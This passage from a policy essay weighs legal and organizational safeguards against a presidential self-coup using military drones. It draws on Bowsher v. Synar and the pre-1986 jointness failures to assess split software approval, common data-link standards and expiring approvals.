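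The safeguards are weakest in the self-coup column because nearly everyone who must agree under them works for the President. Congress could forbid the Secretary to waive a review or take over a signing key, but it can't easily hold the key itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom it can remove. Congress could require that its committees receive the testers' findings and notice of every override at the same time as the Secretary. That would not block an order, but a President would have to assume that his opponents would soon know about it.

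### The price in jointness

The failures that led to the 1986 act, such as those at Desert One and in Beirut, mostly involved divided authority during an operation. Senior review and testing take place long before a launch, so one commander would still be in charge during the operation. But review and testing could leave him with too few drones, or with old ones, much as slow pilot training left commanders short of Predators in 2008.

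Dividing authority over software releases among separate offices could bring back a problem from the 1983 invasion of Grenada, when Army and Navy radios were incompatible. If the two services approved incompatible data links, their drones could not share a target list. A common message standard would prevent this, and separate offices could still sign the code.

Expiring approvals and built-in refusal are riskier, because they can stop a lawful attack after it has begun. A service that could withdraw its approval mid-strike would have a stronger veto than any service chief had before 1986. Congress could prevent this by making an approval last for the whole operation once the drones have launched. The service could still refuse the next renewal, and the commander would know in advance how long his force could fight without it.
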